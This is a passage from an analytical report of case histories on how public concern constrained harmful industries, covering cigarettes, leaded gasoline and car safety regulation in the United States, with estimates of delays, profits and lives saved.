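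The main evidence on the other side comes from *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, led by Peter Lee, a statistician who has advised tobacco companies. It pooled many studies and found that people who smoked only filtered cigarettes had a 31 percent lower risk of lung cancer than those who smoked only unfiltered ones. The reduction was 48 percent for squamous cell cancer, which usually starts in the large airways, but only 16 percent for adenocarcinoma, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

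Part of the disagreement is about statistics. Many of the pooled studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides some of the harm if filters lead people to smoke more. Filters may have reduced one kind of lung cancer, in which case they were more than a cosmetic redesign. The ventilated "light" cigarette is well described as cosmetic, and it may have made smoking more harmful.

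### Who paid for the 1998 settlement

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s, and in four decades the companies had paid them nothing. The companies could outspend any plaintiff, and juries tended to think that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi, which had not chosen the risk, sued to recover what it had spent treating poor patients who smoked. Other states followed. Leaked and subpoenaed documents then showed the public what the companies had known about the harms of smoking, and in November 1998 the largest companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and more after that. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion.

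When the agreement was signed, the two biggest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Americans bought roughly 21 billion packs the next year, so an increase of that size across the industry would bring in about $9.5 billion a year. The payments to all 50 states averaged about $9.8 billion a year, so smokers covered almost all of the cost.

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement made it easy for cigarette companies to pass its cost on to smokers. Each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so they work like a tax on each pack, and every large company faced the same cost. Small companies that had not signed could have undercut the large ones, but the states passed laws requiring them to set money aside for future claims. The states also gained a financial interest in continued sales, and some borrowed against future payments. The states spent little of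 the money on reducing smoking. *How Much Can the USA Reduce Health Care Costs by Reducing Smoking?* (Hall and Doran, 2016) still described American tobacco control programs as poorly funded.

The settlement changed some of the companies' behavior. They gave up billboards and cartoon characters, and had to dissolve three research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The settlement was also a modest constraint on smoking, because people buy fewer cigarettes when prices rise. Studies in rich countries generally find that a 10 percent price increase cuts consumption by about 4 percent. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so the 45-cent increase was about 20 percent, which implies a fall in consumption of about 8 percent. Sales fell by roughly that much in 1999.

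The federal government's lawsuit achieved less. In 2006 Judge Kessler found the companies liable for racketeering, but an appeals court had already ruled that the government could not use racketeering law to recover $280 billion of past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish statements correcting their earlier claims. They appealed, and the statements did not run as advertisements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

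### What reduced smoking

Information about the harms of smoking had an early effect. Cigarette use per American adult rose for most of the century and peaked in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General's report. From 1967 to 1970, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertising also had to give free time to antismoking messages, and consumption fell each year. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, after the companies had offered to withdraw their commercials. The ban also helped the companies by ending most of the free antismoking messages, which had been their most effective opposition on the air. Consumption rose for the next three years.

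Smoke-free laws relied instead on complaints from nonsmokers, who had their own reason to be angry once researchers showed in the 1980s that secondhand smoke causes disease. Nonsmokers were the majority, and the industry's argument about free choice did not persuade them. Smoke-free offices and aircraft also gave smokers fewer chances to smoke.

Researchers usually estimate the separate effects of these policies with simulation models. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* estimates them for Brazil, where the smoking rate fell from 35.4 percent in 1989 to 16.8 percent in 2010. The model estimates that the 2010 rate would have been 31 percent without new policies.

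| Policy in Brazil | Estimated cut in the 2010 smoking rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 27.1% | 21.2–32.5% |
| Marketing restrictions | 7.7% | 3.9–11.4% |
| Smoke-free laws | 7.6% | 3.9–11.3% |
| Help with quitting | 5.5% | 1.3–24.8% |
| Health warnings | 4.4% | 2.2–6.5% |
| Mass media campaigns | 3.5% | 1.8–5.3% |
| All policies together | 45.9% | 27.8–66.4% |

The ranking depends on effect sizes that the modelers took largely from earlier research, so the table applies those findings to Brazil more than it tests them. It also leaves out lawsuits. In the United States, the effects of lawsuits are hard to separate from those of prices, because the most important legal settlement reduced smoking mainly by making cigarettes more expensive.

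About 25 percent of American adults smoked in 1993, so roughly half of the decline in smoking since the mid-1960s came before the state lawsuits and the release of most of the tobacco companies' internal documents. Anger at the companies cannot explain that half, and taxes, fear of cancer and dislike of other people's smoke are better explanations. Anger probably mattered more afterwards, when it made tobacco companies embarrassing allies for politicians. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates that without the policies adopted after 1993, the share of men who smoked only cigarettes would have been 35 percent higher in 2017.

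### Deaths avoided and deaths that still occurred

The best-known estimate of lives saved by tobacco control comes from Holford and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*. They used national health surveys to reconstruct how many people born in each period started and stopped smoking between 1964 and 2012, then estimated what those numbers would have been if tobacco control had never begun. To estimate the deaths avoided, they applied the death rates of smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked to both the actual and hypothetical smoking patterns and compared the totals.

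The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports that tobacco control helped 8.0 million people avoid an early death, and that they gained 19.6 years each on average. Smoking killed another 17.7 million people over the same period, so tobacco control prevented about 31 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. That share grew from 11 percent in the first decade to 48 percent in 2004–2012.

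The range around the 8.0 million estimate is narrow, at 7.4 to 8.3 million, but it reflects only the alternative histories that the researchers considered plausible. Nobody knows how many Americans would have smoked without the 1964 report. The method also attributes all of the difference between the actual and alternative histories to tobacco control, whether it came from a law, a doctor's advice or a change in fashion. The estimate therefore measures the effect of the whole campaign against smoking, and public anger was only part of that campaign.

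### Menthol and nicotine

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes in 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had none. The law banned most cigarette flavors and descriptions such as "light", and required companies to get FDA approval before selling new tobacco products. But cigarettes already on the market by February 2007 could stay without any review, menthol was exempt from the flavor ban, and the FDA could not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold after the ban on "light". The company had supported the law, while its main rivals opposed it and complained that it would protect the market leader.

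The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022. Menthol cools the throat, which makes smoking easier to start, and menthol brands account for more than a third of American cigarette sales. The proposal drew about 175,000 comments in three months. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that Rutgers University researchers later found that 97 percent were form letters opposing the ban, and that nearly half used wording from campaigns by Reynolds or Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA. The Biden administration postponed the rule indefinitely in April 2024, citing the volume of feedback, and the government dropped it after Donald Trump took office.

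The letters may have been an excuse. Agencies normally respond to the substance of comments, not their number. President Biden needed the votes of Black Americans in 2024, and about 80 percent of Black smokers use menthols. Some civil rights and police groups that had received tobacco money also warned of biased policing. Either way, the companies presented a rule against their product as unpopular, even though the letters mostly ignored its effect on health.

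A limit on nicotine would threaten the industry even more. Cigarette makers have for decades been able to remove most of the nicotine from tobacco. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a cap about 95 percent below the level in ordinary brands, which would make cigarettes far less addictive, but no cap has taken effect. The government has also closed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's smoking office.

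### Answers to the five questions

Government action lagged the main studies by 15 to 33 years. Congress required a warning on packs in 1965, 15 years after the studies, but the same law blocked the Federal Trade Commission's plan to require warnings in advertisements. If the label did little, the next possible constraints are state and federal taxes, but Congress left the federal tax at 8 cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while inflation removed more than two-thirds of its value. The industry's voluntary agreements helped to fill the gap. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a British company shows that the industry knew these agreements were ineffective and used them to head off mandatory rules.

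The product hardly changed in the ways that mattered. An ordinary cigarette in 2026 is still addictive and still causes cancer.

The rate of harm from smoking has fallen, but the US model estimates that annual tobacco deaths rose from about 355,000 in 1993 to 399,000 in 2017, because the population grew and aged and because smoking kills people decades after they start. Other official estimates are about 480,000 deaths a year, including those from secondhand smoke. Most of the benefit from recent policies is still to come. The model estimates that policies adopted between 1993 and 2017 had prevented about 436,000 deaths by 2017 and will have prevented 7.5 million by 2067.

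Cigarette sales fell sharply while profits rose. Altria sold about 170 billion cigarettes in the United States in 2008 and made a little under $5 billion in operating profit from them. In 2024 it sold fewer than 70 billion and made more than $10 billion in operating profit from its smoking products. Its profit per cigarette rose about fivefold, well ahead of inflation, because the company raised its prices and the remaining smokers, who are addicted, kept buying. Public health measures constrained the business by greatly reducing how much people smoked, but they did not make it unprofitable.

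Some of the harm moved from cigarettes to other nicotine products. About 7 percent of American adults now use e-cigarettes, which are probably much less dangerous for a smoker who switches completely but can addict people who never smoked. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that looser FDA rules could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches onto the market. The FDA said in September 2026 that it was reviewing its approval process for new tobacco products. Subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds had sued over the process, arguing that slow reviews kept their products off the market while illegal Chinese ones were sold in large numbers, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

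Cigarettes remain common outside the United States. In 2008 Altria spun off its foreign business as Philip Morris International, which is not subject to American sales rules or the 1998 settlement. According to *Smoking Cessation, or How to Avert Half a Billion Premature Deaths* (2024), about 1.1 billion people worldwide smoke, and at least half of them will probably die from smoking.

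## Case history: leaded gasoline

American companies began selling gasoline with tetraethyl lead in 1923 because it stopped engine knock, in which fuel burns too early and limits an engine's power. The lead reached anyone who breathed city air or played in roadside dirt, including people who, unlike smokers, had not chosen to buy the product. Companies stopped selling it in 1925 after public alarm, but resumed about a year later. Most American gasoline then contained lead for half a century, until government action and carmakers' needs led to its removal.

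### The deaths at Bayway

Scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on the industry's data. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the additive's effect at General Motors, admitted that the company had no experimental data but thought the average street would be free of detectable lead.

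General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve anything the Bureau published about it.

Between October 26 and 30, 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, and 35 of the other 44 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York's newspapers ran daily stories about "looney gas". New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines released its reassuring findings the day after the fifth death, and scientists at Harvard and Yale attacked them. Reporters then learned of deaths at two other plants, and the *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at one of them.

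Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference for May 20, 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. Rosner and Markowitz say the company announced the suspension at the end of the conference, and they treat it as a significant victory for the critics. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”*, dates the suspension to May 5 and calls it a masterful public relations exercise. If Nriagu's date is right, Ethyl had removed the most urgent reason for a ban before the conference began.

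### What the 1926 committee tested

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of scientists, which had about seven months to reach a conclusion. It examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 drove or serviced cars that used leaded gasoline, 57 did similar work with unleaded gasoline, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. Sales resumed that June.

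A study like this could detect poisoning that appeared in adult men within about two years, but not the effects of decades of exposure, of nearly every car burning leaded fuel, or of lead on children, whom it did not include. The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic diseases "of a less obvious character" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The Public Health Service instead left the follow-up to Ethyl, and the public heard that leaded gasoline had been found safe.

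Public anger improved safety in the factories, where Ethyl adopted the committee's recommended precautions, partly to head off legislation, but it had no lasting effect on the lead in exhaust. Cumming had told the conference that no federal law would let the Public Health Service act even if the additive proved harmful. Most of the public health experts there also thought it unfair to ban the product without definite proof of harm. Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist who advised a labor group on the issue, was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, and he wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting the product.

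### Kehoe's rule

Nobody had measured the additive's risk when the 1925 conference met. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the industry to prove such a substance harmless before general use. Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the industry, promised that Ethyl would stop selling the additive as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard, but said nobody should discard something so useful "on the basis of opinion".

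Kehoe's rule prevailed, and Nriagu explains why it suited the company either way. If the additive was harmless, the company was right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proof would take a long time, because every study leaves some uncertainty and the industry would be paying for most of the studies. In the delay formula, the chance of a penalty stayed close to zero as long as no independent researchers were studying the additive.

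The industry reasonably argued that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, and one of its defenders was still making this point in 1975. But Henderson's rule could have worked with a lower standard of proof, and the difficulty of proving safety did not justify letting the seller do nearly all the testing.

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. For the next four decades he had a near monopoly on data about lead, according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). Kehoe found lead in the blood of factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the whole factory was contaminated, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too. But the villagers ate from dishes that contained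 lead, so they were also a poor comparison group.

Kehoe also treated lead poisoning as something a person either had or did not have. He told the Senate in 1966 that doctors had not seen it develop in young children with blood lead below about 80 micrograms per deciliter. American health officials now act at 3.5 micrograms, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

### Clair Patterson's measurements

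Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident. He was measuring lead isotopes to find the age of the Earth, but lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He built a very clean laboratory, which let him compare modern lead levels with those in ancient ice, deep-sea fish and mummies. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people did before industry, and he argued that the level Kehoe called "normal" was only typical of the industrial era.

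Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see his faults. At Senate hearings in 1966, Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural levels of lead from typical ones, and Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." In a 1992 letter, Patterson alleged that representatives of Ethyl had offered to fund research favorable to their cause, that the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended his contracts after he refused, and that some of his university's trustees tried to get him fired.

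Patterson had ended the industry's control over the evidence, but he had not shown how much harm a given amount of lead in gasoline did. The government staff who wrote the first rule left his studies out of their case for this reason and because they expected the industry to attack the studies in court.

### The rule and the lawsuit

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the newly created EPA the legal authority that Cumming had lacked. Two of its young employees, a doctor just out of training and a recent graduate in his first full-time job, drafted the rule on lead. They describe the work in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009).

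The EPA proposed the rule in February 1972. The lead and oil industries opposed it, and so did the federal health department, whose secretary wrote that there was no firm evidence of harm to the general public. Some doctors feared it would distract from lead paint, which caused the most severe poisonings. The EPA revised its case to focus on children swallowing contaminated dirt and dust. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then sued, and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, during an oil shortage. Senior officials had called the rule politically impossible, and Bridbord and Hanson think their colleagues expected them to fail and so left them alone.

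Ethyl challenged the rule, and a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court set it aside in January 1975. The full court reversed the panel in March 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, accepting the agency's argument that the Clean Air Act let it protect the public without irrefutable evidence of harm. The decision in effect ended Kehoe's rule for gasoline, but the EPA postponed its limits on refineries until October 1979.

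No new disaster like Bayway preceded the 1973 rule. The environmental movement of the 1960s had helped to produce the Clean Air Act, but few people were angry about lead in particular. The rule depended more on the Act, new science and a lawsuit by a pressure group.

### Trading lead credits

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules that was widely expected to weaken them, but in October 1982 the EPA tightened them. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, refiners changed sides because the public firmly opposed the rollback, and because those that had already invested in making unleaded fuel did not want competitors to escape the cost. New evidence from government health researchers also made weakening the rules harder to defend. This is the clearest case of public opinion affecting the outcome, and what public opinion did here was protect an existing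 rule from the kind of decay that John Coffee describes.

Small refineries still often lacked the equipment to replace lead cheaply, so the EPA let refineries trade lead allowances. Each refinery could use an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, and one that used less could sell the difference to one that used more (Newell and Rogers 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

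Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. Refinery A makes 100 million gallons with 0.8 grams in each, so it uses 80 million of the 110 million grams it is allowed and can sell credits for the other 30 million. Refinery B makes 50 million gallons with 1.7 grams in each, so it uses 85 million grams, 30 million more than it is allowed, and can buy A's credits to cover the excess. Together they still average 1.1 grams per gallon. At the early price of under a cent a gram, B would pay less than $300,000.

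In 1985 the EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams, and in 1986 to 0.1. Refineries that got below the 1985 limit could save credits for use through 1987, and they saved 10.6 billion grams' worth. Trading and saving credits cut the industry's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. Loeb argues that these savings mattered most because they made agreement on a stricter rule possible. The system also had a loophole that let service stations earn credits by adding alcohol to leaded gasoline, which lowered its average lead content. About 600 of them were soon sending the EPA reports full of errors.

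The 1985 rule was easy to justify even without counting its health benefits. The EPA expected it to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 but save car owners about $900 million on maintenance, because lead corrodes engines and exhaust systems. The United States banned lead in gasoline for cars in 1996, when hardly any remained.

### Catalytic converters

The main rival explanation for the end of leaded gasoline is the catalytic converter, which removes other pollutants from car exhaust. Lead ruins converters, and most new American cars had them from the 1975 model year, so the EPA required gas stations to sell unleaded fuel. Leaded gasoline would then have disappeared as people replaced their old cars.

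Newell and Rogers attribute most of the decline to this turnover. They cite an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36 percent of the reduction in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. By 1981 the limits and new cars together had reduced lead as much as new cars alone would have by around 1987. Since the refinery limits did not start until late 1979, the converter's share of the whole decline since 1975 was probably larger than 64 percent.

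General Motors, the largest carmaker, no longer had a stake in the lead additive when its catalytic converters required unleaded fuel. The company and Standard Oil had sold their interest in Ethyl in 1962, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*.

Concern about lead therefore ended leaded gasoline several years sooner, but it would probably have ended anyway. Concern about general air pollution deserves more credit, because carmakers adopted catalytic converters to meet standards under the Clean Air Act. Bridbord and Hanson add that a health rule protected the phase-out in case someone developed a converter that tolerated lead, and that it encouraged countries whose cars did not need converters to act against lead. They may overrate the rule because they wrote it, but their second point is hard to dismiss.

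### What the delay cost

Children's blood lead fell quickly once gasoline contained less lead. The average fell from 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976 to 3.2 in 1994, according to *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)*. The share of young children with levels above 10 micrograms per deciliter fell by 98 percent between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Lead was also being removed from paint and food, but blood lead closely tracked the use of leaded gasoline in many countries, which makes the change in gasoline the most likely main cause of the decline.

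McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the total IQ lost to childhood lead exposure among Americans alive in 2015. They used blood tests of 11,616 children in national surveys from 1976 to 2016. No national tests existed for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead levels back to 1940 from leaded gasoline use, based on how the share of children at each level had changed with gasoline use from 1976 to 1993. They then counted how many people from each birth year were still alive and applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each level of lead.

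"Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood" found that about 170 million people, more than half the population, had more than 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood as young children. The estimated loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points, and those born in the next five years lost 5.7. Both groups were born after Patterson's paper, and together they account for about 239 million of the lost points, or 29 percent.

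These figures overestimate the harm from gasoline alone, because they include lead from paint, food and pipes. They are least certain for the worst years, since the surveys started after gasoline lead had peaked. But they leave out people who had died by 2015 and every harm other than lost IQ.

### Other countries and small aircraft

Japan was the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, when its stocks ran out in July 2021. The United Nations estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

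Many small planes with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration's final transition plan keeps the goal of ending the use of leaded fuel in the United States by 2030 but leaves the detailed schedule unsettled. Alaska has until 2032. The agency has approved an unleaded fuel for a growing list of engines, but approval does not ensure that pilots buy it. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that a San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded alternative.

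### Lag, product, harm, profit and displacement

The lag was about 50 years counting from the public warnings of 1925, or about ten counting from Patterson's paper. The early warnings were good predictions but had little data behind them, so some of the doubt in 1925 was honest. But the longer figure better measures the delay Kehoe's rule caused, because independent research in the 1930s could have supplied the data. The temporary bans of the 1920s do not shorten the lag, since they ended before most people had been exposed.

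Leaded gasoline faced a much stronger constraint than cigarettes did because the product changed completely. Harm also fell sharply, although old lead remains in city soil.

Gasoline remained profitable. Refiners could replace lead for less than two cents a gallon, and although the industry had warned that the first rule endangered as many as 50 refineries, Bridbord and Hanson know of only one small, old refinery that closed and blamed it. Additive makers lost their American market for car fuel, but carmakers and oil companies kept their markets. By the 1980s, leaded gasoline was therefore no longer a severe test of whether public concern can overcome profit. It was a severe test in 1925, when the industry won because carmakers were counting on the additive for more powerful engines.

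Some of the harm shifted to other countries and other chemicals. Leaded gasoline stayed on sale in poorer countries for decades after Americans began giving it up. In the United States, other additives replaced about a third of the octane that refiners lost in the final lead cuts. One of them, MTBE, later leaked into groundwater, which led several states to ban it.

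## Case history: cars

Leaded gasoline could disappear without anyone driving less, but car deaths were harder to prevent because much of the danger came from speed, which was a main reason to buy a car. Traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, at least three times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

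Public anger over these deaths did not slow cars down. Federal rules on car design came 40 years later and have saved hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of them car occupants.

### Speed governors and jaywalking

In 1920 most city people regarded streets as public space where children could play, and they blamed drivers for accidents. *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007) reports that courts and police generally agreed with them. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries almost always made the car owner pay. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour, but police could rarely enforce such limits, so many people wanted cars to have governors, devices that cap an engine's speed.

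In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and other motoring interests paid for a large campaign against it. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, supporters bought quarter-page advertisements, while opponents bought full pages warning that the law would keep out visitors whose cars had no governor. Voters rejected it by about seven to one. Advertising alone probably does not explain so large a margin. Many people who were angry about children killed by cars may still have been unwilling to accept slower cars.

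The vote frightened the industry into trying to shift public blame to pedestrians. Motoring groups promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for country people who did not know how to behave in a city. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the middle of the block. In a New York safety parade, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T hit him repeatedly.

The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, a trade group, gave reporters blank forms for describing accidents, analyzed the completed forms and sent its conclusions back to the papers. George Graham, the car manufacturer behind the plan, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of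 accidents, and he suspected a "smoke screen".

Los Angeles then wrote the new view of streets into law. A commission dominated by motoring groups hired a graduate student to draft a traffic code, which from January 1925 confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. Police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let bystanders laugh at them, which avoided a court fight over pedestrians' traditional rights. According to ITS International's *Walk Don't Walk Actually Just Don't Walk*, a national conference based its model traffic ordinance of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles code, and American jaywalking laws descend from it.

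Cigarette companies could tell a jury that smokers had chosen the risk. Carmakers could not say this about a child playing in the street, but once streets were seen as meant for cars, the child was breaking a rule. Norton shows that the industry planned this change and that newspaper coverage moved in the direction it wanted. The campaign's effect is harder to judge, because the number of cars nearly tripled during the 1920s and the new drivers had their own reasons to prefer clear streets.

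### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 act

For decades afterwards, traffic safety mostly meant teaching people to drive and walk carefully. By the 1950s, researchers were studying what injured people inside a car during a crash, such as rigid steering columns and doors that flew open. A few carmakers offered optional lap belts from 1956, but no federal law set safety standards for cars sold to the public.

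Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes but preferred to spend money on styling. His first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car whose rear suspension he blamed for drivers losing control. General Motors hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned his acquaintances about his private life. Reporters exposed the investigation in March 1966, and the company's president, James Roche, apologized at a televised Senate hearing. Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously that summer.

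The federal government was already moving toward regulating car safety when the scandal broke. Congress had ordered safety standards for the government's own cars in 1964, Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings on traffic safety in 1965, and President Johnson had proposed a bill days before the story about the detectives came out. Johnson's bill would have let the government wait for voluntary standards, while the act Congress passed required it to issue binding ones. The company's treatment of its critic had embarrassed Congress more than the 47,000 road deaths of 1965. As with the drug law of 1938, the scandal probably explains the strength of the law better than its existence.

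Nader's main example was the Corvair, but government tests in 1972 showed that it handled no worse than similar cars. The case for protecting people inside a crashing car was still sound, so the law did not depend on the Corvair.

### Twenty-eight years to an air-bag rule

The first restraint standard, issued in 1967, required seat belts in new cars. Most people did not wear them (as late as 1983, only about 14 percent did), so regulators turned to automatic restraints, which protect people even if they do nothing. These were either air bags or door-mounted belts that wrapped around the passenger as the door closed. In 1969 the government proposed requiring automatic restraints, and the rule then changed repeatedly.

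| Year | Decision | When new cars would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Government adopts a rule | January 1972 |
| 1972 | Government revises it | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Government postpones it | August 1976 |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends it | No date |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | Reagan administration withdraws it | No date |
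| 1984 | Government issues a new rule after a court defeat | Model years 1987 to 1990 |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags specifically | Model year 1998 |

Some of the public anger was about the safety rules themselves. Most 1974 models would not start unless people in the front seats had buckled their belts. Drivers hated the device, and Congress banned the government from requiring it. In 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found automatic restraints practical and affordable but suspended the rule requiring them because he expected people to resist them.

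The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency created to enforce the 1966 act, withdrew the requirement in 1981 for a different reason. Regulators had expected air bags in 60 percent of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of those belts. NHTSA concluded that a rule costing about $1 billion might do little good. In effect, the industry chose a cosmetic redesign, and the government used the weakness of that redesign as a reason to drop the requirement.

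State Farm, an insurer that paid for crash injuries, sued. The Supreme Court wrote in its 1983 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring air bags alone. Five also found that it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, while four disagreed. The Court ordered the agency to reconsider the rule and give proper reasons, but not to restore it.

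The 1984 rule was to lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belt use. Carmakers lobbied for such laws, but too few met the government's conditions, so the rule survived. The lobbying may have saved more lives than the rule did in its early years. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015) estimates that the lives saved each year by all car safety equipment rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, mainly because new state laws led people to use the belts already in their cars.

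Carmakers at first met the rule almost entirely with automatic belts. Buyers preferred air bags, and in 1988 Chrysler committed to switching to them. Every new car had two air bags by model year 1997, a year before the legal deadline.

The requirement therefore took effect 28 years after the first proposal and 22 years after the date set in 1972. The practical delay was shorter, since more than half of new cars had a driver's air bag by 1993, about 17 years after that date. Some caution was justified, because by January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 191 children in fairly minor crashes, most of them in cars with the early, more forceful designs.

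In 1977 the government predicted that automatic restraints would prevent 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed that air bags would cut the risk of death by 40 percent, but crash records later showed a cut of about 12 percent for drivers. Kahane estimates that air bags saved 2,930 lives in 2012, when nearly every vehicle had them. Because a delay pushes back every later year's benefit, the number of lives lost is roughly the years of delay times the lives saved per year. At 2,000 to 3,000 lives a year, a 17-year delay led to roughly 34,000 to 51,000 deaths.

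### Counting the lives saved

Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, started with the number of deaths and estimated how many more people would have died in the same crashes without each safety device. Suppose 381 drivers died in frontal crashes while wearing belts in cars with air bags. Air bags cut such deaths by 25.3 percent, so without them 381 ÷ 0.747, or 510, would have died. Belts cut deaths by 42 percent, so without belts or air bags, 879 would have died. Steering columns that collapse on impact cut deaths by 12.1 percent, so without any of the three devices, 1,000 would have died. In this example, the three devices together saved 619 lives.

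The percentages come from comparing drivers with front passengers in the same crashes. Many cars once had an air bag only for the driver. In the crashes studied, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died in cars with no air bags, a ratio of 0.932. In cars with only a driver's air bag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.827. The second ratio is 11 percent lower, and differences in speed or road conditions cannot easily explain the gap because both people were in the same crash.

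By this method, safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the 2012 figure. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent over the period. Kahane attributes about half of that improvement to vehicles and the rest to causes such as better roads, less drunk driving, better medical care and a smaller share of young drivers. Only 2,935 of the people saved were outside cars or on motorcycles.

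*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, a later NHTSA publication, estimates that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019. These totals include deaths prevented by equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the net benefits to the federal requirements. That share depends on a judgment about what companies would have done anyway, and some may have installed equipment early because they expected a rule.

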